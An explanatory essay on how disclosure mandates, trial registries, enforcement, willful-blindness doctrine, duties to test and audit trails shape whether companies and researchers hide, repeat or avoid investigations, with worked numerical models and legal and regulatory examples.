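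Bates and colleagues suggest replacing the single threshold with a licence that lets a company earn more if its evidence is stronger. The licence can take any form as long as a worthless product would on average earn no more than the trial costs. For a trial that costs 10, the regulator could allow profits of 100 for a result that a worthless product would reach 5% of the time, and 600 for one it would reach 1% of the time. A worthless product would then earn 100 with probability 4% and 600 with probability 1%, an average of 10. Companies could choose from a menu of such licences before the trial, so those with good drugs could pick the one that suits them. Regulators do not normally cap profits this way, and they would have to be able to measure and limit what each drug earns.

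The simple threshold also requires the regulator to estimate what approval is worth, which the company has reason to understate. The threshold ignores how much a mistake would harm patients. A drug for a rare disease would face a lenient test because its market is small, even if a useless treatment would harm those patients as much as any others.

A threshold works only if the regulator has first decided what counts as a worthless product. In the earlier example, a drug five percentage points worse than its competitor had a 92% chance of passing a non-inferiority trial with a ten-point margin. If passing is worth 200, the company expects to earn 184 from a trial that costs 10. The regulator's 5% false-positive rate does not deter the company, because that rate applies only to drugs at least ten points worse.

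Companies must also pay for each trial. If every trial costs 10 and has a 5% chance of winning 200, repeating a failed trial in secret earns nothing on average. But a company that can analyze one trial's data in five independent ways has a 23% chance of at least one false positive, so it wins about 45 on average and still pays only 10. The regulator therefore still needs a pre-analysis plan to keep the false positive rate at 5%.

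## Why registration depends on investigations being costly and detectable

A company can defeat a registry by running trials it never registers. Whether this pays depends on how much another trial costs, how likely it is to succeed and what the company loses if somebody finds out.

### When a secret tester stops

Suppose approval is worth V to the sender and a hidden test costs c. Each hidden test also carries a probability p of detection, which leads to a fine F. Running another test is worthwhile as long as:

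chance of a positive × V > c + p × F

The sender only has to consider whether the next test is worth its cost. Each negative result makes the next positive less likely, so if the next test isn't worth its cost, no later test will be either.

In the example with up to five secret tests, half of products are good and each test is right 80% of the time. The first test is positive with probability 0.50. After one negative, the product has only a 20% chance of being good, so the next test is positive with probability 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32. This probability falls to 0.235 after two negatives and 0.209 after three. It never falls below 0.20, because even a bad product tests positive 20% of the time.

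| Cost of a hidden test (c + pF) | Most tests the sender will run | Receiver's belief after one positive |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.50V | 0 | – |
| 0.32V to 0.50V | 1 | 0.80 |
| 0.235V to 0.32V | 2 | 0.73 |
| 0.209V to 0.235V | 3 | 0.67 |
| 0.20V to 0.209V | 4 or more | 0.63 or less |
| Below 0.20V | No limit | 0.50 |

A cost of 0.30V therefore allows two tests. At 0.19V, the sender keeps testing until a test is positive. Every product eventually gets a positive test, so the receiver learns nothing from the result. Only a narrow range of costs leads to a limit that is finite but large. For example, a sender would stop after exactly five tests only if the cost were between about 0.2006V and 0.2023V. A modest fall in cost can therefore turn a sender who runs at most three tests into one who continues until a test is positive. Felgenhauer and Schulte (2014) derive the same limits for a sender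 who faces no fine in *Strategic Private Experimentation*.

Registration makes an unregistered test an offence, which adds an expected fine of pF to its cost, where p is the chance of detection and F is the fine. If a test already costs 0.30V, where V is the value of approval, an expected fine of 0.03V is enough to hold the sender to one test. If a test costs almost nothing, the expected fine has to exceed 0.32V. This requires a fine above 0.64V if the chance of detection is 50%, and above 32V if it is 1%, which few companies could pay. As testing gets cheaper, registration therefore depends more on detecting unregistered tests.

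An American company that spends a year ignoring a notice about missing trial results could owe about $3 million, which is only 0.3% of the value of a $1 billion approval.

### Demanding more positive results

A receiver who cannot make hidden tests more expensive can ask for more positives. Suppose each test costs 0.15V and nobody detects hidden ones, so a single positive is worthless as evidence. If the receiver asks for two positives, a sender whose first two tests are both negative gives up, because getting two positives from there would cost too much. A sender with one positive in the first two tests carries on until there is a second. Working this out for each requirement gives:

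| Positives required | Good products approved | Bad products approved | Receiver's belief after approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 0.50 |
| 2 | 96% | 36% | 0.73 |
| 3 | 79% | 10% | 0.89 |
| 4 | 0% | 0% | – |

If the receiver asks for four positive results, nobody runs any tests. Felgenhauer and Schulte show that no required number works when tests are free, because every sender can then collect as many positive results as the receiver wants. A high number is also impractical if the receiver has time for only a few results.

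Cheaper computing may have forced researchers to provide more evidence for each claim. In the economics journal *Econometrica*, appendices grew from about 6% of the average article in 1985 to 21% in 2009, though this growth may have other causes. Evidence is also less persuasive when the sender has more at stake. A small environmental group can persuade a policymaker with evidence that would not be enough from a large firm, because the firm would have kept searching longer for favorable evidence.

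Felgenhauer and Loerke (2017) find that secret tests can give the receiver better information than public tests if the sender also designs the tests. The sender then persuades the receiver less often.

The stopping rule suggests why a registry that made every test public could hurt the judge. The prosecutor's best public test flagged all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the 70 innocent ones. Suppose he can instead test in secret, and each test costs him 5% of what a conviction is worth to him. He would repeat a test that flags 43% of innocent people, as that one does, until it came out positive, so the judge would ignore it. She can believe a test that flags every guilty person and fewer than 5% of innocent ones, because repeating it would not be worth the cost. She then convicts about three innocent people, instead of the 30 she would convict with the registry.

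### Who knows that a trial took place

The cost of trials is not enough to prevent secret repetition for the most valuable drugs. Bates and colleagues consider a simplified version of the FDA's usual standard, which requires two successful trials, each with a 2.5% false-positive rate. An ineffective drug has a 0.0625% chance of passing both. If the two trials cost $50 million together and approval is worth $10 billion, a company loses $44 million on average by testing a drug it knows is ineffective.

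That calculation assumes the company runs only two trials. If it could repeat failed trials in secret, it would need 80 on average to get two successes. The 80 trials would cost about $2 billion, leaving a profit of $8 billion. The company cannot do this in practice because it could not hide 78 failed trials.

A drug trial involves many people who do not work for the sponsor. Patients sign consent forms. An ethics committee approves the protocol and keeps a dated file. Somebody has to make and ship the drug and the placebo, and an insurer may cover injuries. Any of these people can show that the trial existed without knowing its result, and an inspector can then check whether it is in the registry.

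Suppose each patient in an unregistered trial has a one in a thousand chance of exposing it. The chance of exposure is then 39% for a trial with 500 patients and 86% for one with 2,000. Larger trials, which would persuade a regulator most, are therefore the hardest to hide.

Dahm, González and Porteiro (2018) note in *The Enforcement of Mandatory Disclosure Rules* that hidden results can also come out through lawsuits, whistle-blowers and journalists. The chance of this falls with confidentiality agreements and rises with legal protection for whistle-blowers. They quote the AllTrials campaign, which wants the bodies that approve trials to check whether the results are made public.

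A researcher can run a regression on data they already have in seconds, without involving anyone else, and delete the output. The archive that supplied the data may have a record of who downloaded it but not of how many analyses they ran, and a simulation doesn't need an archive. Both c and p are therefore close to zero, and will stay there as AI systems make such analyses even easier to run, so no realistic fine will stop the researcher.

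When a study uses existing data, nobody can verify from the registry entry alone that the researcher followed a single plan made in advance. An economist who registers late may have tried many analyses first, and one who files several sealed plans can reveal only the one that worked. The owner of the data can help by releasing it only to researchers who have already registered a plan. The owner can then confirm that registration came before access to the data, but not how many analyses followed.

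### Experts whom the jury never sees

Litigants can hide tests by spreading them among several expert witnesses, because whichever expert testifies will truthfully describe a single test. In *Expert Mining and Required Disclosure*, Gelbach (2014) considers a lawsuit that depends on whether some soil is contaminated. The test wrongly finds contamination in 5% of clean samples and misses it in 25% of contaminated ones. If the soil is clean, a plaintiff who hires 15 experts to run one test each has a 54% chance of getting at least one report of contamination. If the soil is contaminated, a defendant has a 58% chance of getting a clean report from at least one of three experts, and a 94% chance with ten.

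A single expert who ran the test 15 times would be easier to catch. The other side's lawyers can question a testifying expert before and during the trial, and the judge can exclude evidence from an unreliable method. But US federal rules ordinarily protect non-testifying experts from such questions, and it is unsettled whether a party has to name them.

Experts are also cheap compared with what is at stake. If each one charges $50,000 and a favourable report is worth $10 million, the cost is 0.5% of V, far below either error rate, so neither side has a reason to stop before it gets the report it wants. On average, a plaintiff with clean soil would need 20 experts, costing $1 million, and a defendant with contaminated soil would need four, costing $200,000. If both sides do this, the jury hears one expert on each side whether or not the soil is contaminated.

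Judge Richard Posner proposed that lawyers should have to name every expert they approached, so that a jury would know if a party's witness was the twentieth it had tried. Gelbach argues that this would reduce expert shopping but not end it. Suppose a test misses contamination 20% of the time and wrongly finds it 5% of the time, and the jury initially puts the probability of contamination at 50%. One negative result lowers that probability to 17%. If a second expert then finds contamination, the probability rises to 77%, because the test misses contamination four times as often as it gives a false alarm. A plaintiff with one negative report may therefore hire a second expert even if the jury will hear about both.

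That need not be a bad thing, since a jury that knows both results is better informed than one that knows only the first. A stricter rule that excluded every expert after the first would save money and remove the incentive to shop around, but it would punish a party whose first expert simply wrote a poor report. Gelbach does not decide which rule is better.

Both rules rely on lawyers to disclose the experts they consulted but did not use. Gelbach thinks professional norms and penalties for lawyers caught hiding experts might be enough, since much of the exchange of evidence before a trial already depends on honesty. A scheme proposed by the law professor Christopher Robertson relies less on lawyers' honesty. An intermediary would assign experts without telling them which side was paying, and would report how many a party had consulted.

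Even an honest count of the experts a party approached would miss some of the selection, because the party can read experts' published opinions and approach only the one who seems likely to agree. The small number of complaints about expert shopping does not show that it is rare, because the rules that protect unused experts also hide the practice from courts.

### When enforcement discourages research

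A regulator that responds to hidden results with more inspections and higher fines can reduce the amount of research, even when the expected fine is too low to make sellers disclose bad results. In an earlier example, buyers paid 0.5 for a product they believed the seller had not tested, and a seller who could hide bad results gained 0.25 from a test. Suppose the test costs 0.2 and the expected fine for hiding a bad result is 0.12. Half of all results are bad, so the fine lowers the value of a test by 0.06, to 0.19, and the seller stops testing. A seller who already had a bad result would still hide it, because staying silent earns 0.5.

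Dahm and colleagues find the same effect in a model where a regulator inspects products whose sellers have reported nothing. If the inspection finds a fault, the regulator also learns whether the seller knew about it, and imposes a fine if so. Let p be the chance that an inspection finds a fault, and S what the seller earns from a silent product that passes. A seller with a bad result gains (1 − p) × S by hiding it and risks p × F, so the smallest fine that ensures honesty is:

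F = S × (1 − p) / p

Raising p from 20% to 40% would cut this fine from 4S to 1.5S if S stayed the same. But better inspections give buyers more confidence in a silent product, which raises S. If S rises to more than 2.7 times its old level, the regulator needs a higher fine as well as more inspections.

Buyers' confidence can also make a test pointless. In one of the paper's examples, 40% of products are safe. The buyer and seller together gain 3,010 from a safe product and lose 1,990 from a harmful one. The seller has a free test that gives a clear answer 60% of the time, and buyers want to be at least 51% sure that a product is safe.

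If inspections find 34% of harmful products, buyers are only about 50% sure that a product is safe when it passes inspection and the seller discloses nothing about it, so they insist on proof. The seller runs the test and sells the 24 products it proves safe. If inspections find 36% and the fine is high enough to ensure honesty, buyers are just confident enough to buy any product that passes. Testing could then only reduce sales, so the seller stops doing it. Buyers get all 40 safe products but also about 38 harmful ones, and the average gain per product falls from 722 to 440.

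The regulator has to use the same policy in another market, where inspections do more good. The total gain across the two markets is 1,227 with the 34% policy and 933 with the 36% policy. It is 1,208 with far more inspections, and 1,161 with few inspections but very high fines. Dahm and colleagues conclude that the best policy may leave some concealment.

Dahm and colleagues' example is better evidence that strict enforcement can stop research than that concealment is worth tolerating. Under the 34% policy, buyers in the first market never buy without proof, so a seller gains nothing by hiding a bad result. Dahm and colleagues also say that enforcement often improved welfare in the examples they explored.

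Franke and Simons (2023), in *Enforcement and disclosure*, find that enforcement can discourage companies from volunteering good news. In their model, companies must report their value only if it is below a threshold. Stricter enforcement removes some of the worst companies from the silent group, so investors think better of companies that stay silent, and fewer good companies disclose. Investors hear from fewer companies overall, although prices become more accurate on average.

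Franke and Simons also find that better detection increases compliance more than higher penalties do. Suppose companies are worth between 0 and 100, and those worth less than 50 must report. The less a company is worth, the more likely its failure to report is to be detected, up to a maximum of 80%, and the penalty equals the amount by which the company misled investors. Companies worth less than about 19 then comply. Raising all detection rates by a quarter extends compliance to companies worth up to 25, while raising the penalty by a quarter extends it only to those worth up to 22.

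### From repeated testing to faking

So far, senders could hide results but not invent them. Felgenhauer shows that registration can encourage researchers to fake results. His researcher gains 1 from publishing a true claim and less from publishing a false one. The odds are the same as in the five-test example, each test costs 0.15, and faking a positive result costs 0.75, which can include the risk of punishment. If publishing a false claim is worth 0.7, the researcher faces these choices:

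| Negative results so far | Gain from one more test | Gain from faking |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.320 | 0.100 |
| 1 | 0.122 | 0.010 |
| 2 | 0.029 | −0.032 |
| 3 | 0.0002 | −0.045 |
| 4 | −0.007 | −0.049 |

Without registration, the researcher runs up to four tests and then gives up, and the editor's expected payoff is 0.204. Registration allows only one test. If it is negative, faking is worth 0.01 and giving up is worth nothing, so the researcher fakes a positive result. The editor therefore publishes every claim, true or false, and the editor's expected payoff falls to 0.

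Registration never has the opposite effect in this model. A researcher who would fake after several negative results would be even more willing to fake after one, when the claim is more likely to be true. But registration can still help with researchers who do not fake. The outcome depends on how much they gain from publishing a false claim:

| Gain from a false claim | Most tests without registration | Editor's payoff without registration | Editor's payoff with registration |
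|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.55 | 2 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 0.55 to 0.69 | 3 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| 0.69 to 0.75 | 3 or more | 0.25 or less | 0 |
| Above 0.75 | No limit | 0 | 0 |

Only the researchers in the second row produce better evidence. Those in the first row stop after two tests anyway. Limiting them to one makes no difference to the editor, because after one negative and then a positive, the claim has a 50% chance of being true, and the editor neither gains nor loses on average by publishing it.

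The harm also depends on the cost of faking. The researcher who gains 0.7 from a false claim would get 0.76, before costs, from faking after one negative result. If faking cost 0.77, this researcher would give up instead, and registration would raise the editor's payoff from 0.204 to 0.30. If it cost less than about 0.70, the researcher would eventually fake with or without registration. Registration therefore does harm with this researcher only if faking costs between about 0.70 and 0.76.

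The editor in this model accepts every positive result, however suspicious. Felgenhauer notes that an editor would do better to reject results from researchers who are certain to fake them. Felgenhauer and Xu (2020) argue in *The Face Value of Arguments with and without Manipulation* that asking for stronger evidence can also make faking more attractive, because it makes it harder to succeed by experimenting.

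Attempts at replication make faking riskier, and the witnesses who make a trial hard to hide also make it hard to fake. A researcher who invents 500 patients also has to invent their consent forms and hospital records. A regression on public data is hard to fake because anyone can run it again. Registering such a study is therefore unlikely to drive a researcher to fraud, but the researcher can still try hundreds of regressions before registering one.

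## Duties to investigate and the doctrine of willful blindness

Disclosure mandates, registries and analysis plans apply only to investigations that someone decides to conduct. A duty to report what you know can even give you a reason not to find out, as it did for the sellers who stopped testing once they had to publish the results. The SEC's rule has the same gap because it covers only known trends.

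Courts can treat people who deliberately avoided learning a fact as if they had known it. Legislators and regulators can go further and require people to investigate.

### When courts treat ignorance as knowledge

Many criminal laws punish only people who act knowingly. In *United States v. Jewell* (1976), a stranger in Tijuana paid Jewell $100 to drive a car to Los Angeles, and customs officers found 110 pounds of marijuana in a hidden compartment. Jewell said he had noticed the compartment but didn't know what was in it. A federal appeals court upheld his conviction because a jury could find that he had deliberately avoided learning the truth.

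The Model Penal Code, which the American Law Institute published in 1962 for states to copy, has a similar rule. Under section 2.02(7), people know a fact if they are aware of a high probability that it exists, unless they actually believe that it does not. Whether they took steps to avoid finding out is irrelevant. Judge Anthony Kennedy dissented in *Jewell* because the trial judge had not told the jury about the high-probability requirement or the exception for actual belief.

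The Supreme Court set a stricter test in *Global-Tech Appliances, Inc. v. SEB S.A.* (2011). SEB held a US patent on a deep fryer whose outside stays cool. Pentalpha, a subsidiary of Global-Tech, copied an SEB fryer that it had bought overseas and that had no US patent markings. It then hired a lawyer to check for patents but, as the law firm Finnegan notes, did not tell him that the product was a copy. He missed SEB's patent and cleared the fryer for sale.

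SEB could win only if Pentalpha knew that its customers' sales in the United States would infringe a patent. A lower court found that Pentalpha had deliberately disregarded a known risk, and counted this as knowledge. *Seeking Clarity With 'Willful Blindness'* explains that the Supreme Court replaced this standard with a stricter one but still ruled for SEB, eight to one. Under the Court's test, a willfully blind person believes that a fact is highly probable and takes deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. The Court could see no reason for Pentalpha to withhold information from its lawyer except to be able to deny knowledge later.

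According to the Congressional Research Service's *Intent Standard for Induced Patent Infringement*, the Court had never before held that willful blindness can substitute for knowledge. The test may now apply to every federal crime that requires knowledge.

### Which senders escape

In the running example, half of all products are good and a test is right 80% of the time. Suppose a company runs a small pilot study and the result is negative. The chance that the product is bad rises from 50% to 80%. If the company then cancels its main study to avoid confirming that the product is bad, it probably meets both parts of the *Global-Tech* test.

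But serious harms are usually unlikely to begin with. If only 5% of products are harmful, the same pilot result raises the chance of harm to 17%. That is a good reason to investigate further, but it is hardly a high probability, so the company can cancel the main study without meeting the test for willful blindness. Courts have not said what percentage would be enough.

The table shows whether each test would probably treat the sender as knowing about a harm that turns out to be real.

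| Sender | Model Penal Code | *Global-Tech* | Lower court's "known risk" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancels a study after a pilot suggests an 80% chance of harm | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cancels a study after a pilot suggests a 17% chance | No | No | Yes |
| Suspects an 80% chance but never plans a study | Yes | No | Yes |
| Never had grounds for suspicion | No | No | No |
| Suspects an 80% chance and hires an expert, but hides the reasons | Yes | Yes | Yes |
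| Tells the expert everything and believes the expert's all-clear | No | No | No |

The third row shows an odd effect of requiring deliberate steps. A company that plans a study and then cancels it is more likely to be found willfully blind than a company that had the same suspicions but never planned a study. The company that cancels can also give another reason, such as a tight budget, and the opposing party must then prove that it was avoiding the answer.

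A sender who never had grounds for suspicion escapes liability under every test, which is fair if the harm was a surprise. But a company can deliberately avoid grounds for suspicion by not running pilot studies.

Delegation can also leave knowledge divided among a company's employees. If one employee knows about the complaints and another knows about the ingredient that could explain them, neither may suspect anything. Courts usually attribute to a company what its employees learn in the course of their work, so a chief executive who tells the staff to keep bad news to themselves does not make the company ignorant. But courts disagree about whether a company knows the sum of what its employees know.

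Even if a court finds that a sender was willfully blind, it can only punish the sender. Nobody has run the missing test, so the receiver still doesn't have the result.

### Whether deliberate ignorance is as bad as knowledge

Blackman (2011), in *Willful Blindness and Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB*, quotes the Court's explanation of the doctrine. The traditional argument is that people who shield themselves from clear evidence are as blameworthy as people who know the truth. The Court added that anyone who knows enough to avoid proof of a fact effectively knows it.

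Kennedy, by then a Supreme Court justice, was the only dissenter in *Global-Tech* and found neither argument convincing. He thought that willful blindness is not knowledge, and that judges should not extend a law by analogy when Congress could have done so itself. He also doubted that the two are always equally blameworthy. A defence lawyer who avoids finding out whether a client is lying may be less culpable than one who knowingly helps the client lie.

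How much blame an ignorant person deserves may depend on what they would have done if they had known the truth. Suppose two companies each suspect that a product is dangerous and decide not to check. One would have withdrawn the product if a test had confirmed the danger, and the other would have gone on selling it. The second seems as bad as a company that knowingly sells a dangerous product. The first seems better, although it avoided the test that would have made it stop. A court can rarely determine which kind of company it is dealing with.

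A more practical argument for treating ignorance and knowledge alike is that punishing ignorance more lightly would give a company that suspects a problem a reason not to investigate. Equal treatment removes that reason, but only once the suspicion is strong enough for the doctrine to apply.

### Investigating before speaking, and while in charge

Some duties to investigate apply even to people who suspect nothing. Section 11 of the Securities Act makes a company liable for a false registration statement no matter how careful it was. The company's directors and the offering's underwriters can escape liability by proving that they investigated reasonably and had good grounds to believe the statement was true. For sections certified by an expert, such as an auditor, they need only show that they had no good reason for doubt.

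In *Escott v. BarChris* (1968), a company that built bowling alleys had overstated its sales and hidden its customers' difficulties in paying. The underwriters had asked the managers sensible questions but made almost no attempt to check the answers against the company's records. The court held the underwriters liable even though they did not know the truth, because a reasonable investigation would have revealed it.

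A company also risks liability if it gives an opinion without investigating. Omnicare, which supplied drugs to nursing homes, said in a registration statement that it believed its contracts were legal. The federal government later accused it of taking kickbacks from drug manufacturers, and investors sued. In *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015), the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion is not a false statement of fact merely because it turns out to be wrong. But the opinion can still mislead investors, who expect an opinion on a legal question to have some basis. If a company says it believes its conduct is lawful without disclosing that it never consulted a lawyer, the statement may be a half-truth.

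This does not oblige a company to consult anyone. It can say openly that it has not investigated, or offer no opinion. It also does not have to mention every fact that counts against an opinion it gives, such as one junior lawyer's doubts when six senior colleagues approved the contracts.

Company directors have a duty to stay informed. Caremark, a health care company, paid about $250 million after federal investigators accused it of paying doctors to refer patients. In *Caremark* (1996), a Delaware court said that directors must try in good faith to set up a system that brings such problems to their attention. Under *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), shareholders can hold directors liable for completely failing to set up a system or consciously ignoring an existing one.

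Shareholder suits accusing directors of failing to monitor their company are hard to win, because directors who set up even a poor reporting system have not completely failed to create one. In 2019, the Delaware Supreme Court let shareholders of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker, proceed with such a suit after its products caused a listeria outbreak that killed three people. They alleged that tests had found listeria in the factories for years, but that the board had no committee on food safety and no regular time to discuss it.

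### Why manufacturers avoid toxicity research

Wagner (1997), in *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products*, argues that American liability law discourages companies from studying the long-term dangers of their products. People who fall ill usually have to prove that the product can cause their disease, so they lose if nobody has studied whether it can. A company that finds a danger has funded evidence that can be used against it, while a reassuring result brings it little benefit because customers can seldom compare long-term risks.

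Suppose a chemical has a 10% chance of having caused $500 million of illness, and only a $5 million study could show whether it did. A company that runs the study expects to pay $55 million in total, while one that doesn't pays nothing, because the victims cannot prove their case. In Polinsky and Shavell's model, strict liability gives a firm a reason to test, but the model assumes victims can collect compensation.

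Wagner proposes shifting the burden of proof to manufacturers that have not tested adequately. In the example, a company without a study might then owe the full $500 million even if its chemical was harmless, so it would do better to pay for the study.

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 lets the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) order tests of chemicals. Originally, the agency first had to find that existing data were inadequate and that the chemical either might pose an unreasonable risk or was reaching people or the environment in large amounts. The less anyone knew about a chemical, the harder it was to show that it might be risky. The Government Accountability Office reported in 2005 that the EPA had required tests on fewer than 200 of the 62,000 chemicals already on sale when it began its reviews in 1979. Congress made tests easier to order in 2016, partly by letting the agency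 require them without first finding a risk when it needs the data to evaluate a chemical.

The Act also requires companies to tell the EPA immediately if they obtain information that reasonably supports the conclusion that a chemical presents a substantial risk. This covers worrying results from a pilot study, so a company that cancels the main study may still have to report them. In 2005 DuPont agreed to a $16.5 million settlement over claims that it had failed to report what it knew about PFOA, a chemical it used to make Teflon. Because the duty covers only information a company has obtained, a company that had never studied PFOA would have had nothing to report.

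The European Union's REACH regulation, in force since 2007, requires companies to register a chemical with safety data before they make or import a tonne or more of it a year. The relevant article is headed "No data, no market". A company that puts off testing therefore has to wait longer to sell. The data requirements increase at 10, 100 and 1,000 tonnes, which keeps costs down for chemicals that few people encounter. Regulators can ask for data without first suspecting that a chemical is harmful.

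### Studies that the FDA orders after approval

Drug companies can have an incentive to investigate, because the FDA often approves a drug on condition that the company studies it further. Since 2007 the agency has been able to set deadlines for these studies and fine companies that miss them, and it can withdraw approval, as MedShadow explains. Companies also agree with the FDA to run some studies that no law requires.

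Suppose a drug earns $100 million a year and a study has a 20% chance of ending its sales. If the company has to finish the study before selling the drug, each year of delay costs it $80 million on average. If it can sell the drug first, each year of delay earns it $20 million on average.

*The Drugs and Devices Have Been on the Market for Years* (Hilzenrath, 2026), a KFF Health News investigation, found that the FDA listed hundreds of studies as delayed, some by more than a decade. One was a safety study of Tavneos, a drug for rare autoimmune diseases. The FDA approved Tavneos in 2021 although some of its own experts objected, partly because there was little safety data. By autumn 2025 the company had enrolled 21 of the 300 patients it planned to study. Liver damage was one of the risks the study was supposed to measure, and the FDA had meanwhile identified dozens of cases that the drug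 possibly or probably caused.

RAPS's *Study*, a news article from a society for regulatory professionals, describes a more encouraging paper in *JAMA Network Open*. Companies had completed 76 (86%) of the 88 trials they had to run or had agreed to run when their drugs were approved, and had published results for 67 of those 76.

Both reports can be right. *FDA finds most postmarketing requirements, commitments progressing on schedule* (Eglovitch, 2026) cites FDA figures showing that 1,147 of the 1,636 required studies still open in fiscal 2024 (70%) were on schedule, but the other 489 were not.

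A list of open studies also makes delays look more common than they are, because late studies stay on the list longer than punctual ones. Suppose the FDA orders 100 studies a year, each due in four years, and 80 finish on time while 20 take 12 years. At any moment, 560 studies will be open and 160 of them will be overdue. So 29% of open studies will be overdue, even though only 20% of all studies finish late.

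That cannot be the whole explanation, because studies followed from the start also do worse than the 88 trials. Of 316 studies that the FDA required in fiscal 2018, companies had completed 35% by fiscal 2024, and another 24% were delayed. The *JAMA Network Open* paper covered 59 of the 370 drugs it considered, and its 88 trials are far fewer than the 299 studies that the FDA requires in an average year. The paper counted only requirements imposed when a drug was approved, whereas the FDA's *Report on the Performance of Drug and Biologics Firms* (2026) also includes requirements added later and laboratory toxicity studies. The agency also keeps a study open until it decides that the company has met the requirement, which can be some time after the trial ends. The 86% is therefore encouraging for the trials in the paper, but it does not estimate the rate for all the studies the FDA orders.

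Studies in children take longer. RAPS also reports that companies had completed 28% of 256 required paediatric studies after a median of 5.6 years, and 53% were still under way. Many of the unfinished studies may not have been late, since the FDA had projected a median of 5.5 years from approval to completion.

Companies also tend to miss deadlines when the FDA approves a drug early, based on preliminary evidence, and asks for a trial to confirm that it works. HCPLive describes a study that found most of these trials were unfinished by the agreed date and manufacturers faced few consequences. A more recent law lets the FDA require the confirmatory trial to be under way before it grants early approval, though a company can still recruit patients slowly.

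The orders seem to produce research that companies would not otherwise do. Mezher (2019), in *Study Finds Few Voluntary Postapproval Trials for First Approved Indication*, reports that companies without such an obligation rarely ran further trials of a drug in its approved use. They already had permission to sell it for that use, so a trial could hurt sales more than help them.

Whether patients learn about dangers sooner is less clear. According to AJMC, a study of nearly two decades of approvals found no significant change after the 2007 law in the time before the FDA first acted on a drug's safety. Better surveillance should lead to some earlier warnings, but the drugs approved before and after 2007 may have differed in other ways.

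### When a duty to test is worth its cost

Suppose companies sell 100 products, of which 20 are harmful. Each product is worth 10 to the company and its customers, and each harmful one causes 40 in damage to other people. An untested product causes 8 in damage on average, so a regulator who knows nothing more lets all 100 stay on sale. A test that costs 2 would identify the harmful ones, and withdrawing each one would save 30.

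| Rule | Products tested | Harmful products withdrawn | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure mandate only | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Duty to test only, regulator needs proof of harm | 100 | 0 | −200 |
| Duty to test only, regulator can act on silence | 100 | 20 | 400 |
| Both | 100 | 20 | 400 |

Companies avoid testing when the law requires them only to disclose their results. If they must test but don't have to disclose, they pay for the tests and hide the bad results. A sophisticated regulator can infer those results from a company's silence, since every company has tested, but many laws don't let it ban a product on that basis. The regulator then needs mandatory disclosure as well, as do naive customers, who don't make that inference.

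In this example, the combination is worthwhile only if more than 6.7% of products are harmful. If 3% were harmful, testing them all would cost 200 and save 90. A company whose pilot suggests a 17% chance of harm should therefore run the full test, but it can cancel the study without being willfully blind. This is a reason to base duties to test on a modest level of suspicion or, as REACH does, on how much of a product companies sell.

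A company that has to test and publish can still choose a weak test. Suppose a cheaper test costs 0.5 and catches only one harmful product in ten. Companies will prefer it, because they save money and lose two products instead of 20. The net gain falls from 400 to 10. A product that passes still has an 18% chance of being harmful, barely less than an untested one, although a naive customer may take the pass as proof of safety.

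Real studies can be weak simply because they are small. If a side effect affects one patient in 1,000, a study that gives the drug to 300 patients has a 26% chance of including anyone who has it. With 21 patients, the chance is 2%. A regulator can rule out such studies by stating how rare a harm the company must be able to detect. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of this side effect, the company would need about 3,000 patients.

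## Audit trails: proving that a record is complete and unaltered

An audit trail can settle questions about timing if it shows who did what, when and in what order. A court deciding whether a company cancelled a study to avoid bad news needs to know when the pilot result arrived, and a reader comparing an article with its plan needs to know which came first. To prevent selective reporting, the trail also has to show that nothing is missing.

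In the five-test example, an unaltered log with one positive test leaves the receiver only 60% sure that the product is good. Proof that there was no other test raises that to 80%.

Researchers' ordinary working files rarely prove that a record is complete and unaltered. In *Paths Explored, Paths Omitted, Paths Obscured*, Liu, Althoff and Heer (2019) interviewed researchers behind nine published studies and searched their analysis scripts for alternatives that the articles left out. Some scripts did not contain their full history, so there were probably other attempts that nobody could see.

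### Laboratory records

Companies that keep electronic records required by the FDA must follow a regulation called Part 11. Its section *Controls for closed systems* (eCFR) requires the computer to record the date and time of every action that creates, changes or deletes a record, and a change must not hide what was there before.

Suppose a batch of tablets must contain at least 95% of the labelled dose. An analyst enters 93% at 10:02 and changes it to 96% at 10:40. The trail must preserve both figures and both times, although the analyst does not have to give a reason for the change. Part 11 also restricts access to authorised people, which helps establish who made the change. Where appropriate, the software must enforce the order of steps, for example by hiding a trial's results until someone has locked the analysis plan.

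The requirement for an audit trail dates from 1997, but Buta, in *What 21 CFR Part 11 §11.10(e) Actually Requires of an Audit Trail*, thinks many companies still fall short. In his view, they treat it as a formality that is met once their system logs who changed what and when.

Even a fully compliant audit trail begins only when a record is saved. If the analyst can read a measurement on the instrument's screen before saving it, she can repeat the test until she sees 96% and save only that result, leaving one genuine entry in the trail. To prevent this, the instrument has to save every measurement before anyone sees it.

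### Brokers' records and private messages

SEC Rule 17a-4 requires brokers to keep most of their business records for three or six years. Brokers that kept them electronically used to need storage that nobody could overwrite or erase. Since 2023 they have been able to use an audit trail instead, as the SEC's *Amendments to Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements for Broker-Dealers* (2023) explains. The trail must record every change and deletion, the time of each action and, where applicable, who took it. It must also allow the broker to recreate the original record.

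The SEC's *Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements for Broker-Dealers* (2022) explains the change. Brokers were copying records into unerasable storage that they used for nothing else. SEC staff also usually took records from the brokers' working systems, and asked for the unerasable copies only if they suspected tampering. Some firms wanted a looser rule that required only "appropriate systems and controls". The SEC refused because it wanted examiners to be able to test whether a broker can produce the original of a record that someone has changed.

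The audit trail covers only the final versions of records that brokers must keep. A broker that updates its list of the day's trades every few minutes does not need a trail of each update. This exemption is sensible for trades, but a similar one for research would leave out the abandoned attempts that a reader most needs to see.

The rule addresses completeness in a limited way. According to eCFR's *Records to be preserved by certain exchange members, brokers and dealers*, the system must automatically verify that its storage process is complete and accurate. Where applicable, brokers must also number their storage media, so a missing disk would leave a gap in the numbering. These checks can detect a missing message only if it had entered the system.

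Many bankers and brokers discussed business on WhatsApp and other apps that their firms did not record. By September 2022, financial firms had agreed to pay two US regulators $2.01 billion over these lapses, including $200 million from JPMorgan, according to Fortune (2022). The SEC counts 95 cases and $2.3 billion in penalties since fiscal 2022, or about $24 million a case, according to a release reprinted in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *SEC Announces Enforcement Results for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026).

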